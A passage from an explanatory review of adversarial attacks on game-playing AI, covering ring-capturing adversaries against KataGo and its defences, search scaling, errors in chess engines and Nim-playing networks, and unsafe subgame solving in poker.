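The original adversary's figure is 10% here, lower than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute. The transformer's figure is 467% because it had so little training.

All the adversaries except the gift adversary capture a ring. The continuous adversary got its name because its trainers kept replacing its victim with KataGo's latest network. The big adversary builds a larger, oblong ring. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. The stall adversary passes on its first few turns.

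Retraining and search together work much better than search alone. The original adversary's results against the 2022 network suggest that it would win about 93% of games at 65,536 visits. At that visit count, new adversaries won between 27% and 56% of games against the retrained KataGo networks and the nine-round network. But even 27% is a high win rate against a program that is superhuman with 64 visits.

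Only two results at 65,536 visits are above one half, so only those two give a positive lower bound on exploitability. But every defended program still falls far short of being human-robust. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never take over one of its games and reliably get a much better result. Against all of these ring attacks, an amateur could usually capture the adversary's small group inside the ring before the ring dies.

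The later KataGo networks also had more training on ring positions. The December 2023 network had 3.3 times as much as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much. Yet the new adversaries' win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75% across the three networks. The adversaries' training also differed, so the rise doesn't mean that the networks got worse, but it gives no sign that the weakness was shrinking.

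In February 2024, KataGo's developers defended against the attacks they knew about by adding positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to its training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big adversary, starting from the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network. The training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, and the adversary was still improving when they stopped.

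The adversaries that won at 512 visits searched slightly more than their victims, so Tseng and colleagues checked whether that explained the wins. With no search, the gift, atari and stall adversaries still won 13% to 29% of games against victims with 512 visits. With 64 visits, they won 55% to 91%.

### The baseline for extra search

Search makes any Go program stronger, so an adversary's falling win rate does not by itself show that search is good at fixing the weakness. Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's wins rise as it searches more. As a baseline for this rate, Tseng and colleagues use the victim's games against a copy of itself with fixed search. For a set of possible adversaries, the victim's robustness is its slowest rate against any of them.

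When the victim and its copy search equally, each wins about half the games, and as the victim searches more, the copy's win rate falls towards zero. If an adversary's win rate stays above the copy's as the victim's search increases, the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat itself. This was true of the strongest adversaries against every defended program. But the win rates of the gift and atari adversaries fell fast enough that Tseng and colleagues call the defences fairly robust against them in this one respect.

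An adversary's curve can also be above the copy's only because the adversary starts from a higher win rate. We can compare how fast the win rates fall by converting them to Elo gaps, as for the 2022 network, and dividing the change in the gap by the number of doublings in the victim's search.

| Victim and adversary | Victim's visits | Elo points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds, ninth-round adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | about 30 |
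| KataGo May 2024, big | 4,096 to 65,536 | about 37 |
| KataGo 2022, original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | about 40 |
| KataGo May 2023, cyclic trained further | 4,096 to 100,000 | about 54 |
| KataGo December 2023, continuous | 4,096 to 65,536 | about 70 |
| Nine rounds, atari | 512 to 4,096 | about 270 |
| Nine rounds, stall | 512 to 4,096 | about 300 |

According to the website for KataGo's training run, each doubling of speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points in ordinary games. That estimate applies to games with a few hundred visits per move, and the gain usually shrinks as programs search more. But an early KataGo network still gained roughly 150 points per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000 visits. With each doubling, the attacks in the first five rows therefore lose a fifth to a half as many points as an ordinary opponent would, while the atari and stall attacks lose more.

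The slowest rate determines how much search the nine-round network needs. The network had learned to handle the atari and stall attacks with a few thousand visits, but the ninth-round adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. If its win rate kept falling at the same rate, pushing it below 5% would take about 15 more doublings. That is over two billion visits per move, or more than a week of search at ten million visits per hour.

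So retraining lowered the adversaries' win rates, but it did not clearly make extra search more effective against the attacks that last.

### The gift attack

In the gift attack, the adversary sets up a position in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two KataGo stones at once. KataGo could normally recapture the single stone that took them, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier whole-board position. The adversary arranges the position so that this exchange revives one of its own dead groups.

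A human would not offer the two stones. KataGo's mistake is odd because its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and because the exchange would not help KataGo even without the rule. The adversary is highly specialised to its victim and won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits. KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the resulting positions, so the weakness probably isn't new, but the adversary learned to steer only the December 2023 network into it.

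The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than about a thousand visits. The team's Go expert, who reproduced several of these attacks by hand, beat KataGo this way at 1 visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He argues that the attack needs KataGo's search to value the gift enough to play it without looking closely at what happens next, and that these two requirements conflict. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will play those instead. If there are none, its search will assume the adversary continues in the same area and will find the danger within a few moves.

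In a cyclic attack, the attacker wants the victim to search the area around the ring as little as possible, and this does not conflict with the attacker's other goals. The victim's mistake can also come many moves before the capture, and the attacker can lengthen that gap to defeat a deeper search.

### Why other attacks fade or last

In the atari attack, the adversary gets its victim to build a ring partly out of bamboo joints, each of which is two pairs of stones with a one-line gap between them. This connection is normally safe because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner plays at the other. When the adversary threatens to split a joint, the victim connects it, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. The victim could instead have captured one of the many stones that the adversary had left in atari. Because the loss comes one move after the mistake,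 a search of a few thousand visits usually finds it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the stall adversary builds rings much like those of the original adversary, and its win rate also collapses. Its first moves exploit a KataGo setting that stops the victim from passing. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black, because the victim can answer its opening pass by passing too and win on White's bonus points. Nobody has measured how far ahead the stall adversary's captures are.

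Some of the attacks that still work are hard to carry out by hand. The Go expert needed over 20 attempts to reproduce the continuous attack against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. He succeeded when his last threat against the ring also had an obvious purpose elsewhere, so KataGo may have searched that purpose first. KataGo also chose the losing move in that position with 4,096 visits. The big attack worked on his third attempt, against the same network with 4,096 visits.

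A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Beyond the Board*, which summarizes these experiments, suspected that the attacks delay the collapse until it is too far ahead for the network to see a problem. That fits the gift and atari attacks quite well. A network without search misses the collapse, but it is close enough for a modest search to find. The cyclic attacks that still work against search also rely on the network misjudging rings.

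The length of an adversary's training could also matter. The continuous, big and ninth-round adversaries had more training than the gift, atari and stall adversaries. They also started from cyclic adversaries that already worked against heavy search, whereas the gift and atari adversaries started from an early one that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. But Tseng and colleagues found no single factor that fits every case. The stall adversary, for example, started from the finished cyclic adversary and still failed at high visit counts. None of the six trained directly against a defended network with more than 1,024 visits, yet three kept winning at 65,536.

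Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. The atari adversary had stalled at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits when training stopped. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether it had reached its limit or would have made a similar jump.

The nine-round network may be harder for an outside attacker to exploit than the ninth-round adversary's success suggests. That adversary had first trained against the victims from earlier rounds, which an outsider usually couldn't do, and the two adversaries that trained against only the final version both failed at high visits. But two failures are weak evidence that an outsider couldn't find an attack that works at high visits, and the ninth-round adversary's success shows that one exists. The same adversary also won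 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without ever training against that network.

### Transformers and mixed networks

The original cyclic adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but it is a weak player that had never met a transformer. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The Go expert also beat the transformer by hand at that visit count and found this the easiest of the ring attacks to carry out.

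The adversary beat the transformer even on 13 by 13 boards. This is evidence against the idea that the transformer's 16 layers were too few to judge a ring spanning much of the board, since a network that was too shallow should do much better on small boards. The team also built a ring on an 11 by 11 board in a position where Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the intact ring correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

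A modest increase in search therefore corrected the error in a fixed position on a small board. In full games, where the adversary chooses the position, 65,536 visits were not enough. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

ResTNet, the mixed network that Ju and colleagues trained, lost far fewer games from ring positions than their convolutional network did. It also won more often against a set of KataGo networks at five seconds per move, 60.9% of games compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. The protection varied a lot between openings. ResTNet lost none of its 30 games from one opening and half of them from another.

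They also tested whether the networks had learned to read ladders. They froze each network, added a small output that predicts whether the chased group escapes, and trained only that output. The predictions were right in 59% of ladders for the convolutional network and 80% for ResTNet. Because the frozen layers could not change, ResTNet's better predictions must come from information it had already learned.

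These results do not answer the question about search. In the first version of *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) say that both networks used tree search against the adversary, but they don't give the number of visits for those games or vary it. They note that ResTNet might not withstand other kinds of attack, especially ones that don't depend on reading the whole board. They expect that training it on self-play, not only on human games, could make it harder to beat. There appear to be no published tests of ResTNet against a new adversary trained to beat it, or of ResTNet at high visits.

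### The cost of defence and attack

FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that finding the new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. This is true of the attacks that still win at higher visits. The original adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, while the big adversary took 3,671, the continuous adversary 4,476 and the ninth-round adversary 7,337, counting the adversaries they started from. The gift and atari adversaries took only 1,865 and 1,401 GPU-days, but they win only at low visits.

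The totals overstate the compute needed by an attacker who already has a working adversary. The continuous adversary needed about 1,100 GPU-days of new training and the big adversary 293. These figures are more relevant to the next attacker because the earlier adversaries already exist.

Despite these results, Tseng and colleagues see a way the defender could win. Defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each victim learned to beat the latest adversary without forgetting the earlier ones. They argue that training against a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend a Go program, or might at least mean that finding new attacks takes too much compute.

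The main uncertainty is how many attacks the network needs to be trained against. From round to round, the adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. The inner group was very large in the second round, small in the fourth to sixth, and involved one or more kos in the seventh and eighth. To a human, these are all the same trick, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest. The network did not generalise in this way. Nine rounds of training were too few, and nobody knows whether 90 would be enough.

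Compute is also the bottleneck, since the defender must use it to generate attacks as well as to train against them. Several rounds produced adversaries that were weak above 16 visits, probably because their training got stuck, so the next victim had little to learn from. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways to generate varied attacks with less compute. They also suggest training a program against many different opponents, or updating the victim while the attacker is still learning. The second option would change the problem, since all the attacks here assume a frozen victim.

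### KataGo since 2024

The newest KataGo network targeted in published attacks appears to be from May 2024. That month, the project also released its first network of a larger, 28-block type, which was by far its strongest per visit at the time. Tseng and colleagues did not attack this type because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run it. The project added new strongest networks in March and April 2026.

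*Transformers are here*, an undated announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks as well. They probably came out after May 2026, because KataGo's release notes for that month, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), still describe support for training transformers as experimental and say that the main program can't run them. Neither AI Sensei nor KataGo's pages mention testing these networks against adversaries at any number of visits.

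KataGo's developers have also changed its search. A release in April 2025 made the program properly search both passing and other moves when a pass would end the game, which is relevant to the old passing exploit. In October 2025 they added an optional feature for analysing games. If a user steps forward through a line and KataGo finds a good move it had missed, it saves the result for when the user steps back, which makes the earlier position much easier to solve. During a game, KataGo would first have to find the move by itself.

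Greater strength alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested saved versions of their transformer and of a small convolutional network, and both became easier for the original cyclic adversary to beat as self-play made them stronger. But unlike KataGo's networks, neither was trained on ring positions, so the newer KataGo networks could be more or less vulnerable than the one from May 2024.

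## Chess and Nim: deeper search tested for errors

Perfect play is known for Nim and some chess endgames, so an experimenter can give a program many positions, increase its search and count the wrong moves that remain. For most Go positions, nobody knows which moves are right, so researchers measure a program's weaknesses by the games it loses.

### Two kinds of chess engine

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project modeled on AlphaZero, searches much like KataGo, with a large network that supplies priors and values. Stockfish combines the much older alpha-beta search with a small value network. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) describes that network as only four layers deep and designed for speed on an ordinary processor.

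Alpha-beta search looks ahead a certain number of moves, evaluates the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. It skips lines that cannot affect the answer. Suppose the search has found a move that guarantees White a value of 0.3. It then tries a second move and finds a reply that limits White to at most 0.1. White would never choose the second move, so the search can ignore the other replies to it.

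Haque (2021) explains in the master's thesis *On the Road to Perfection?* that alpha-beta search halves the exponent in the size of the tree if it tries the best moves first. With 35 legal moves per position, looking ahead ten plies (a ply is one move by one player) means searching about $35^{10}$, or $3 \times 10^{15}$, lines of play. In the best case, alpha-beta needs roughly $35^5$, or about 50 million.

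This kind of skipping never changes the result. But Stockfish also drops moves that look bad and searches others less deeply, which can hide a winning line. If the line starts with a queen sacrifice, the position after the sacrifice looks lost, and the search may abandon it before reaching checkmate. Because Stockfish repeats its search at increasing depth, it usually comes back to such a line, but later than it would without these shortcuts.

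Depth is the nominal number of plies a search covers, although shortcuts make many lines shorter. A node is one position the search examines, and for Leela the number of nodes is roughly the number of visits. Node counts are a poor way to compare different engines. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that Stockfish 15.1 needed about 81,000 nodes per move to match Leela at 400 nodes, and 4.1 million when it used its older, hand-written evaluation instead of its network.

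### Endgames with known results

Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on nine endgames with three or four pieces. They used every position where a wrong move changes the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win still counted as correct.

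The experiments compared a strong Leela network from 2021 with a weak one from early in its training. Haque's thesis adds a random 1% sample of a five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The table gives the share of positions in which Leela chose a wrong move. The four-piece figures combine 20.6 million positions from six endgames.

| Leela's visits | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
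|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With three pieces, the strong network made five mistakes in about 54,000 positions without search and none with 400 visits.

Search removes most of the mistakes, but more slowly in the harder, five-piece endgame. Between 400 and 1,600 visits, the strong network's mistakes fell by a factor of eight with four pieces, from 714 to 89, and by a factor of three with five. If the five-piece rate held, Leela would need over a million visits per move to remove every mistake in the five-piece sample, which is only 1% of one endgame. Search also didn't make up for poor training. With four pieces, the weak network made about 80,000 mistakes at 1,600 visits, compared with about 48,000 for the strong network without search.

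Without search, the strong network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, which are rare in its training games. In the endgame of queen against rook, a search of 400 visits corrected all the mistakes close to checkmate but left some far from it. Distance alone does not make a position hard, though, since Leela chose a winning move from the start of its search in the longest win of the five-piece endgame, where checkmate is 131 plies away.

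More search sometimes made Leela's choice worse. In one five-piece position the network's first choice wins, and Leela preferred it for the first 36 visits. It then preferred drawing moves until about 80,000 visits, when it settled on a different winning move. Haque attributes such reversals to the value network, whose errors in evaluating later positions outweigh a correct prior as visits accumulate. Husna and Müller saw similar reversals in Go endgames, some of which KataGo never corrected. In the chess endgames that Haque and colleagues examined closely, a deep enough search always corrected the mistake.

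Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish 15.1 with a later version of Leela on 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish chose wrongly in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. In the four sets of positions where the researchers tested a 400-node search, it greatly reduced both engines' mistakes, and Leela still made fewer. But 400 nodes is a tiny search for Stockfish, so this result is weak evidence of how the engines compare at full strength.

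An opponent can't simply steer the game into these endgames either, because Leela can look up tablebases during play. The tests are mainly useful for measuring how search corrects a network when the right answer is known.

### Forced mates that Leela missed

Even with a strong network, tree search can miss a short forced win. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Stockfish 12 and Leela in which White can force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the right first move a prior of 16.5%, the second highest after a rook check at 35.9%. Leela still had not found the checkmate after searching a million nodes. Zhou and Riis say that alpha-beta search would typically find it almost instantly.

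*Chess AI* (2021) reports a harder case, a composed puzzle that Leela failed to solve with 60 million nodes. Leela used 92.5% of them on a capture and 7.4% on the check that begins the forced mate. The correct first move therefore received more than four million nodes, so the prior at the start of the tree can't have been the only obstacle. The solution includes a sacrifice by a player who is already behind in material, and the search finds no evidence that the sacrifice works until it reaches the checkmate.

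Both examples show that a search can spend millions of visits exploring the right move without discovering that it wins, as KataGo does with rings. They became known because Leela failed on them, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. On each turn, a player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple rule gives perfect play. Write each heap size in binary and count the ones in each column:

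| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The player to move can win if any column has an odd number of ones. The winning move makes every column even, which here means taking the whole heap of nine. Any reply must make some column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again until no counters remain.

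The rule is hard for a network to learn because it depends on parity, whether numbers are odd or even. Adding or removing one counter can reverse the result. If we can't see one large heap, we may learn nothing from the others about who is winning, whereas we can usually get some idea from half of a chess or Go board.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network told winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% of the time with six, and no better than chance with seven. The seven-heap policy network chose winning moves about as often as a random player.

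They then searched single positions with up to four million visits. The table shows how much of the search went to a winning move.

| Visits | Five heaps (1, 3, 5, 5, 9) | Six heaps (1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10) | Seven heaps (1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.68% | 1.56% |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 1.66% |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 53.7% | 0.89% |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 99.1% | 1.15% |

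In the six-heap position, search corrected the network's error. The network favored losing moves, but not strongly enough to keep the search from exploring the others. By 65,536 visits, more than half had gone to the winning move.

The search failed on the five-heap position. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the policy network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. Based on the percentages in the table, the winning move received one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of four million. The search neglected it even though the value network correctly evaluated taking eight as a loss. The whole game, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, has only 3,840 positions, so a program that worked backwards from the end and evaluated each position once would solve it with a thousandth of the effort.

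With seven heaps, the priors were almost uniform and the values were close to zero, so the network gave the search nothing to work with. There are 49 legal moves, so an even split would give each about 2% of the visits, and the winning move in the table got less than that. (Of the three moves that Zhou and Riis list as winning here, one is wrong. Taking seven from the heap of nine loses, and taking three wins.)

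Search corrected the network when its estimates were partly right. When the estimates carried no information, the search had to rely on finished games, and there were too many lines to reach enough of them. Leela did much better on a chess position built to imitate a small Nim game. Its policy network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, but its value network gave the right move a 90% chance of winning, and the search corrected the choice within a few visits.

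Two control experiments suggest that the networks' difficulty with parity is the main cause. Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every position. With the same training method, the tables reached about 80% accuracy and chose moves about twice as accurately as the policy network. They also changed the rules so that each player could only take from their own heaps, which removes parity from the game. The program learned to play this version perfectly within ten rounds of training. But they used small networks and tried few designs, and they don't claim that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim.

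*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) argues that networks face a barrier in Nim if they see only the current position, and lists recent history as one way past it. History helps a program that is already winning because all the binary columns were even before the opponent moved. The program only has to correct for the one heap that changed, without computing the parity of the whole board.

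*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero-style training on two games, including Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting off part of a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner square loses. The programs were strong but not perfect. An additional training signal brought them much closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp, which suggests that what AlphaZero learns from its own searches partly limits how well it plays.

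### Checking an engine against itself

No tablebase covers ordinary chess positions. But some pairs of positions must have the same value, so if an engine gives them different values, at least one is wrong. Fluri and colleagues used four kinds of pairs: a position without pawns and its rotation or reflection, a position and the same position with the two players' pieces swapped, the positions before and after a forced move, and the positions before and after the engine's recommended move.

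The last check used 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. Leela's values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a change of 0.5 is the difference between an even game and one in which a player expects to score 75%. The table shows how often Leela's evaluation changed by more than a given amount after its recommended move was played.

| Leela's visits | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
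|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% | below 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

The first hundred visits removed most of the large inconsistencies. After that, failures declined steadily but slowly, and increasing visits from 400 to 3,200 cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. On logarithmic scales the decline is close to a straight line, with no visible point at which the failures stop. Some of these failures matter in a game. In one position from a master game, Leela with 400 visits recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% before the move to zero after it.

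Random positions probably understate how bad the errors can get. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions where Leela's errors are largest. At 1,600 visits, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 under rotation for between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions the algorithm tried, compared with 0.05% of random ones. The method resembles Lan and colleagues' attack on KataGo with added stones. The algorithm places the pieces directly, so the results don't show that an opponent could reach these positions in a game.

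Stockfish 15.1 failed the same checks. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 2.8% to 5.1% of positions, depending on the check. These rates are much higher than Leela's, but Stockfish's differences are inflated because it reports a certain win once its estimate is high enough, while Leela does so only after finding a forced checkmate.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and had already used it to report inconsistencies in Stockfish. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) repeated that work under the same conditions and found the same inconsistencies. But the original tests used random positions, endgames and checkmate problems, and searched only ten plies deep. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which reviews these tests, reports that Stockfish was much more consistent when tested with deeper searches, positions from real games and different versions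 of the engine.

Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness, because an engine can pass a consistency test by making the same mistake about a position and its mirror image. KataGo might well pass such a test on ring-shaped groups, since it misjudges them in general and not only in one orientation.

### Fortresses

In a fortress, the weaker side holds a position that the stronger side can't break into, however many pieces it has. The best-known example is named after the physicist Roger Penrose. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. Black's own pawns wall in the queen and rooks. The bishops all move on dark squares, so they can't attack White's pawns, which stand on light squares, or White's king, which can keep moving between light squares. The game is a draw as long as White leaves the wall alone.

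A fortress is difficult for both kinds of search. There is no upcoming capture or checkmate to correct the evaluation, so Black still appears to be far ahead at the end of nearly every line. Search counts repeated positions as draws, but the bishops have many ways to avoid repeating. The game is also a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, but that is 100 plies away. An engine that misjudges the position can therefore search far deeper without correcting its error.

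*Diversifying AI* (2023) includes variations on the Penrose position with their true results. One gives Black even more bishops, and another gives White enough extra pieces to be ahead in material, but both are still draws. These variations help distinguish an engine that has memorised the famous position from one that evaluates fortresses correctly.

Misjudging a fortress is usually less serious than misjudging a ring. A chess engine that overrates its winning chances may trade into a drawn position and lose half a point, whereas KataGo's mistake loses it the game. A defender who knew about the weakness could aim for fortresses when losing, but would first need an ordinary position from which they could reach one.

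### From errors to exploits

An error becomes an exploit only if an opponent can lead the engine to it. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which also plays correctly in every other legal position. A champion has zero exploitability but may still make many errors in positions it never allows.

They give the example of Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move takes a single counter, so neither player can change the result. A program that memorised this one move could never lose as first player, even if it misjudged almost every other position.

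Chess engines are not perfect even from the starting position. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, point out that when engines play themselves, sometimes White wins and sometimes Black does, whereas perfect players would get the same result every time. The chess results above show that engines make errors, but they don't show that an opponent can cause those errors on purpose. The only attack on chess discussed so far, by Timbers and colleagues, worked only against an early version of a trained program. The trained attacks that Fluri and colleagues and the 2024 talk describe are all on Go programs. Whether an adversary could reliably beat Leela or Stockfish at full search remains open.

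The endgame and consistency tests also used older engines, Stockfish 15.1 and Leela versions from 2021 to 2023. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) used Stockfish 18 as its reference opponent. Newer versions probably make fewer mistakes, since better-trained networks made fewer in the endgame tests at every search budget. But as with KataGo, greater strength alone would not show whether a chess engine can be exploited.

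## Poker: why solving again during play can add weaknesses

In poker, a program can solve the rest of the hand without error and still become easier to beat. In chess and Go, search goes wrong when the network misjudges positions, but each position still has a correct value, and a search that reaches the end of every line finds it.

### Positions without a value of their own

Kubicek and colleagues explain the problem with a modified game of Matching Pennies. One player, the hider, puts down a coin heads or tails up and covers it. The other player, the matcher, calls heads or tails. If both chose heads, the hider pays the matcher 1. If both chose tails, the hider pays 2. Otherwise nobody pays.

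Suppose the matcher calls heads with probability $x$. On average the matcher earns $x$ against a hider who always chooses heads and $2(1-x)$ against one who always chooses tails. The smaller of these amounts is largest when they are equal, at $x = 2/3$. The matcher's equilibrium strategy is therefore to call heads two-thirds of the time, and the value of the game is 2/3. By the same calculation, the hider's equilibrium strategy is to choose heads two-thirds of the time.

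When the matcher's turn comes, the hider has already chosen heads with some probability $p$. Calling heads earns $p$ and calling tails earns $2(1-p)$, so the position is worth

$$\max\{p,\ 2(1-p)\}.$$

The matcher's position is worth 1 if the hider always chooses heads, 2 if the hider always chooses tails, and 2/3 in equilibrium. Its value depends on how the hider plays, even though the matcher sees the same covered coin each time.

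In poker too, the right decision with one hand depends on the player's plans for all the other hands. A player facing a large bet needs to know how often the opponent would bet that much with a weak hand, and a good opponent chooses that frequency according to how often the player calls.

The best strategy in one part of a game can also depend on the opponent's options elsewhere in the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a game in which only one player, the holder, sees how a coin lands. The holder can sell the coin, gaining 0.50 for heads or losing 0.50 for tails, or keep it and let the other player guess how it landed. The holder loses 1 if the guess is correct and gains 1 if it is wrong. The guesser should guess heads 25% of the time and tails 75%, because the holder then earns the same by keeping the coin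 as by selling it. If we swap the two sale prices, the guesser should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules of the guessing stage are the same.

### Solving with a fixed belief

No-limit Texas hold'em is too large to solve in full, so programs first solve a smaller version that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. The solution to this smaller game is called the blueprint. During play, the program can solve the rest of the current hand in much more detail. The simplest method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible set of hidden cards is, and solves the rest of the hand using those probabilities. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving.

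In *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) used this method for the last betting round of no-limit hold'em. It let their program group hands by how they perform against the hands the opponent is likely to hold, and respond to bets that the blueprint didn't include. They also proved that the method can fail even if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium and the solver makes no mistakes.

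Their proof uses rock-paper-scissors with a hidden first move, and the same problem occurs in Matching Pennies. Suppose the matcher's solver assumes that the hider plays the equilibrium strategy. Calling heads and calling tails then both earn 2/3 on average, so every strategy is optimal and the solver may return "always heads". A hider who always chooses tails then pays nothing, so the matcher's exploitability is 2/3, the largest possible for the matcher in this game. A crude blueprint that calls heads half the time guarantees an average of 1/2, so its exploitability is only 1/6.

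The tie arises because all the moves a player should mix have the same expected value against an equilibrium opponent. The solver therefore can't determine how often to play each move from a correct belief about the opponent.

If the belief is slightly wrong, the solver finds a definite answer that is just as bad. Suppose the blueprint has the hider choosing heads 68% of the time. Calling heads then earns 0.68 on average and calling tails earns 0.64, so the best response is always to call heads. The closer the solver gets to this best response, the more exploitable the matcher becomes.

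Testing only against a known exploit would miss the damage, as with the rock-heavy player. Against a hider who always chooses heads, a matcher who always calls heads wins 1 per game and the 50/50 matcher wins only 1/2, but the matcher who always calls heads is four times as exploitable.

Ganzfried and Sandholm also give a condition under which the method works. Suppose every strategy that is exploitable by more than $\varepsilon$ in the full game is exploitable by more than $\delta$ within the subgame. Then solving the subgame to within $\delta$ leaves the full strategy exploitable by at most $\varepsilon$. In Matching Pennies, the hider has no moves left when the matcher's solver starts, so every strategy for the matcher is unexploitable within the subgame. The condition therefore cannot guarantee an exploitability below 2/3. By contrast, if the first player's only earlier move is public,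 solving what follows is completely safe.

Poker lies between these extremes because the opponent can still bet or fold inside the subgame. This may explain why unsafe solving often lowers exploitability in practice, although it raised exploitability almost tenfold in one of Brown and Sandholm's test games.

### The gadget game

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) describes a way to solve a subgame again without assuming anything about how the opponent reached it. The method records how much the opponent could earn with each hidden hand against the blueprint, then looks for a strategy that doesn't let the opponent earn more with any hand.

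To do this, it solves a gadget game, which adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame. With each hidden hand, the opponent can either take the recorded amount and stop or continue into the subgame. The probabilities of the starting states depend on chance and on the program's own earlier moves, but not on the opponent's.

Take the matcher whose blueprint calls heads half the time. If the coin shows heads, this matcher earns 1/2 on average, and if it shows tails, the matcher earns 1. These become the payments for stopping. If the matcher now calls heads with probability $x$, continuing costs the hider $x$ when the coin shows heads and $2(1-x)$ when it shows tails. The hider picks the cheaper option in each case. As Kubicek and colleagues do, we can give each state a weight of 1, since neither the matcher nor chance has acted yet. The matcher's total is then

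$$\min\{1/2,\ x\} + \min\{1,\ 2(1-x)\}.$$

| Probability of calling heads | Matcher earns if the coin shows heads | Matcher earns if it shows tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 7/6 |
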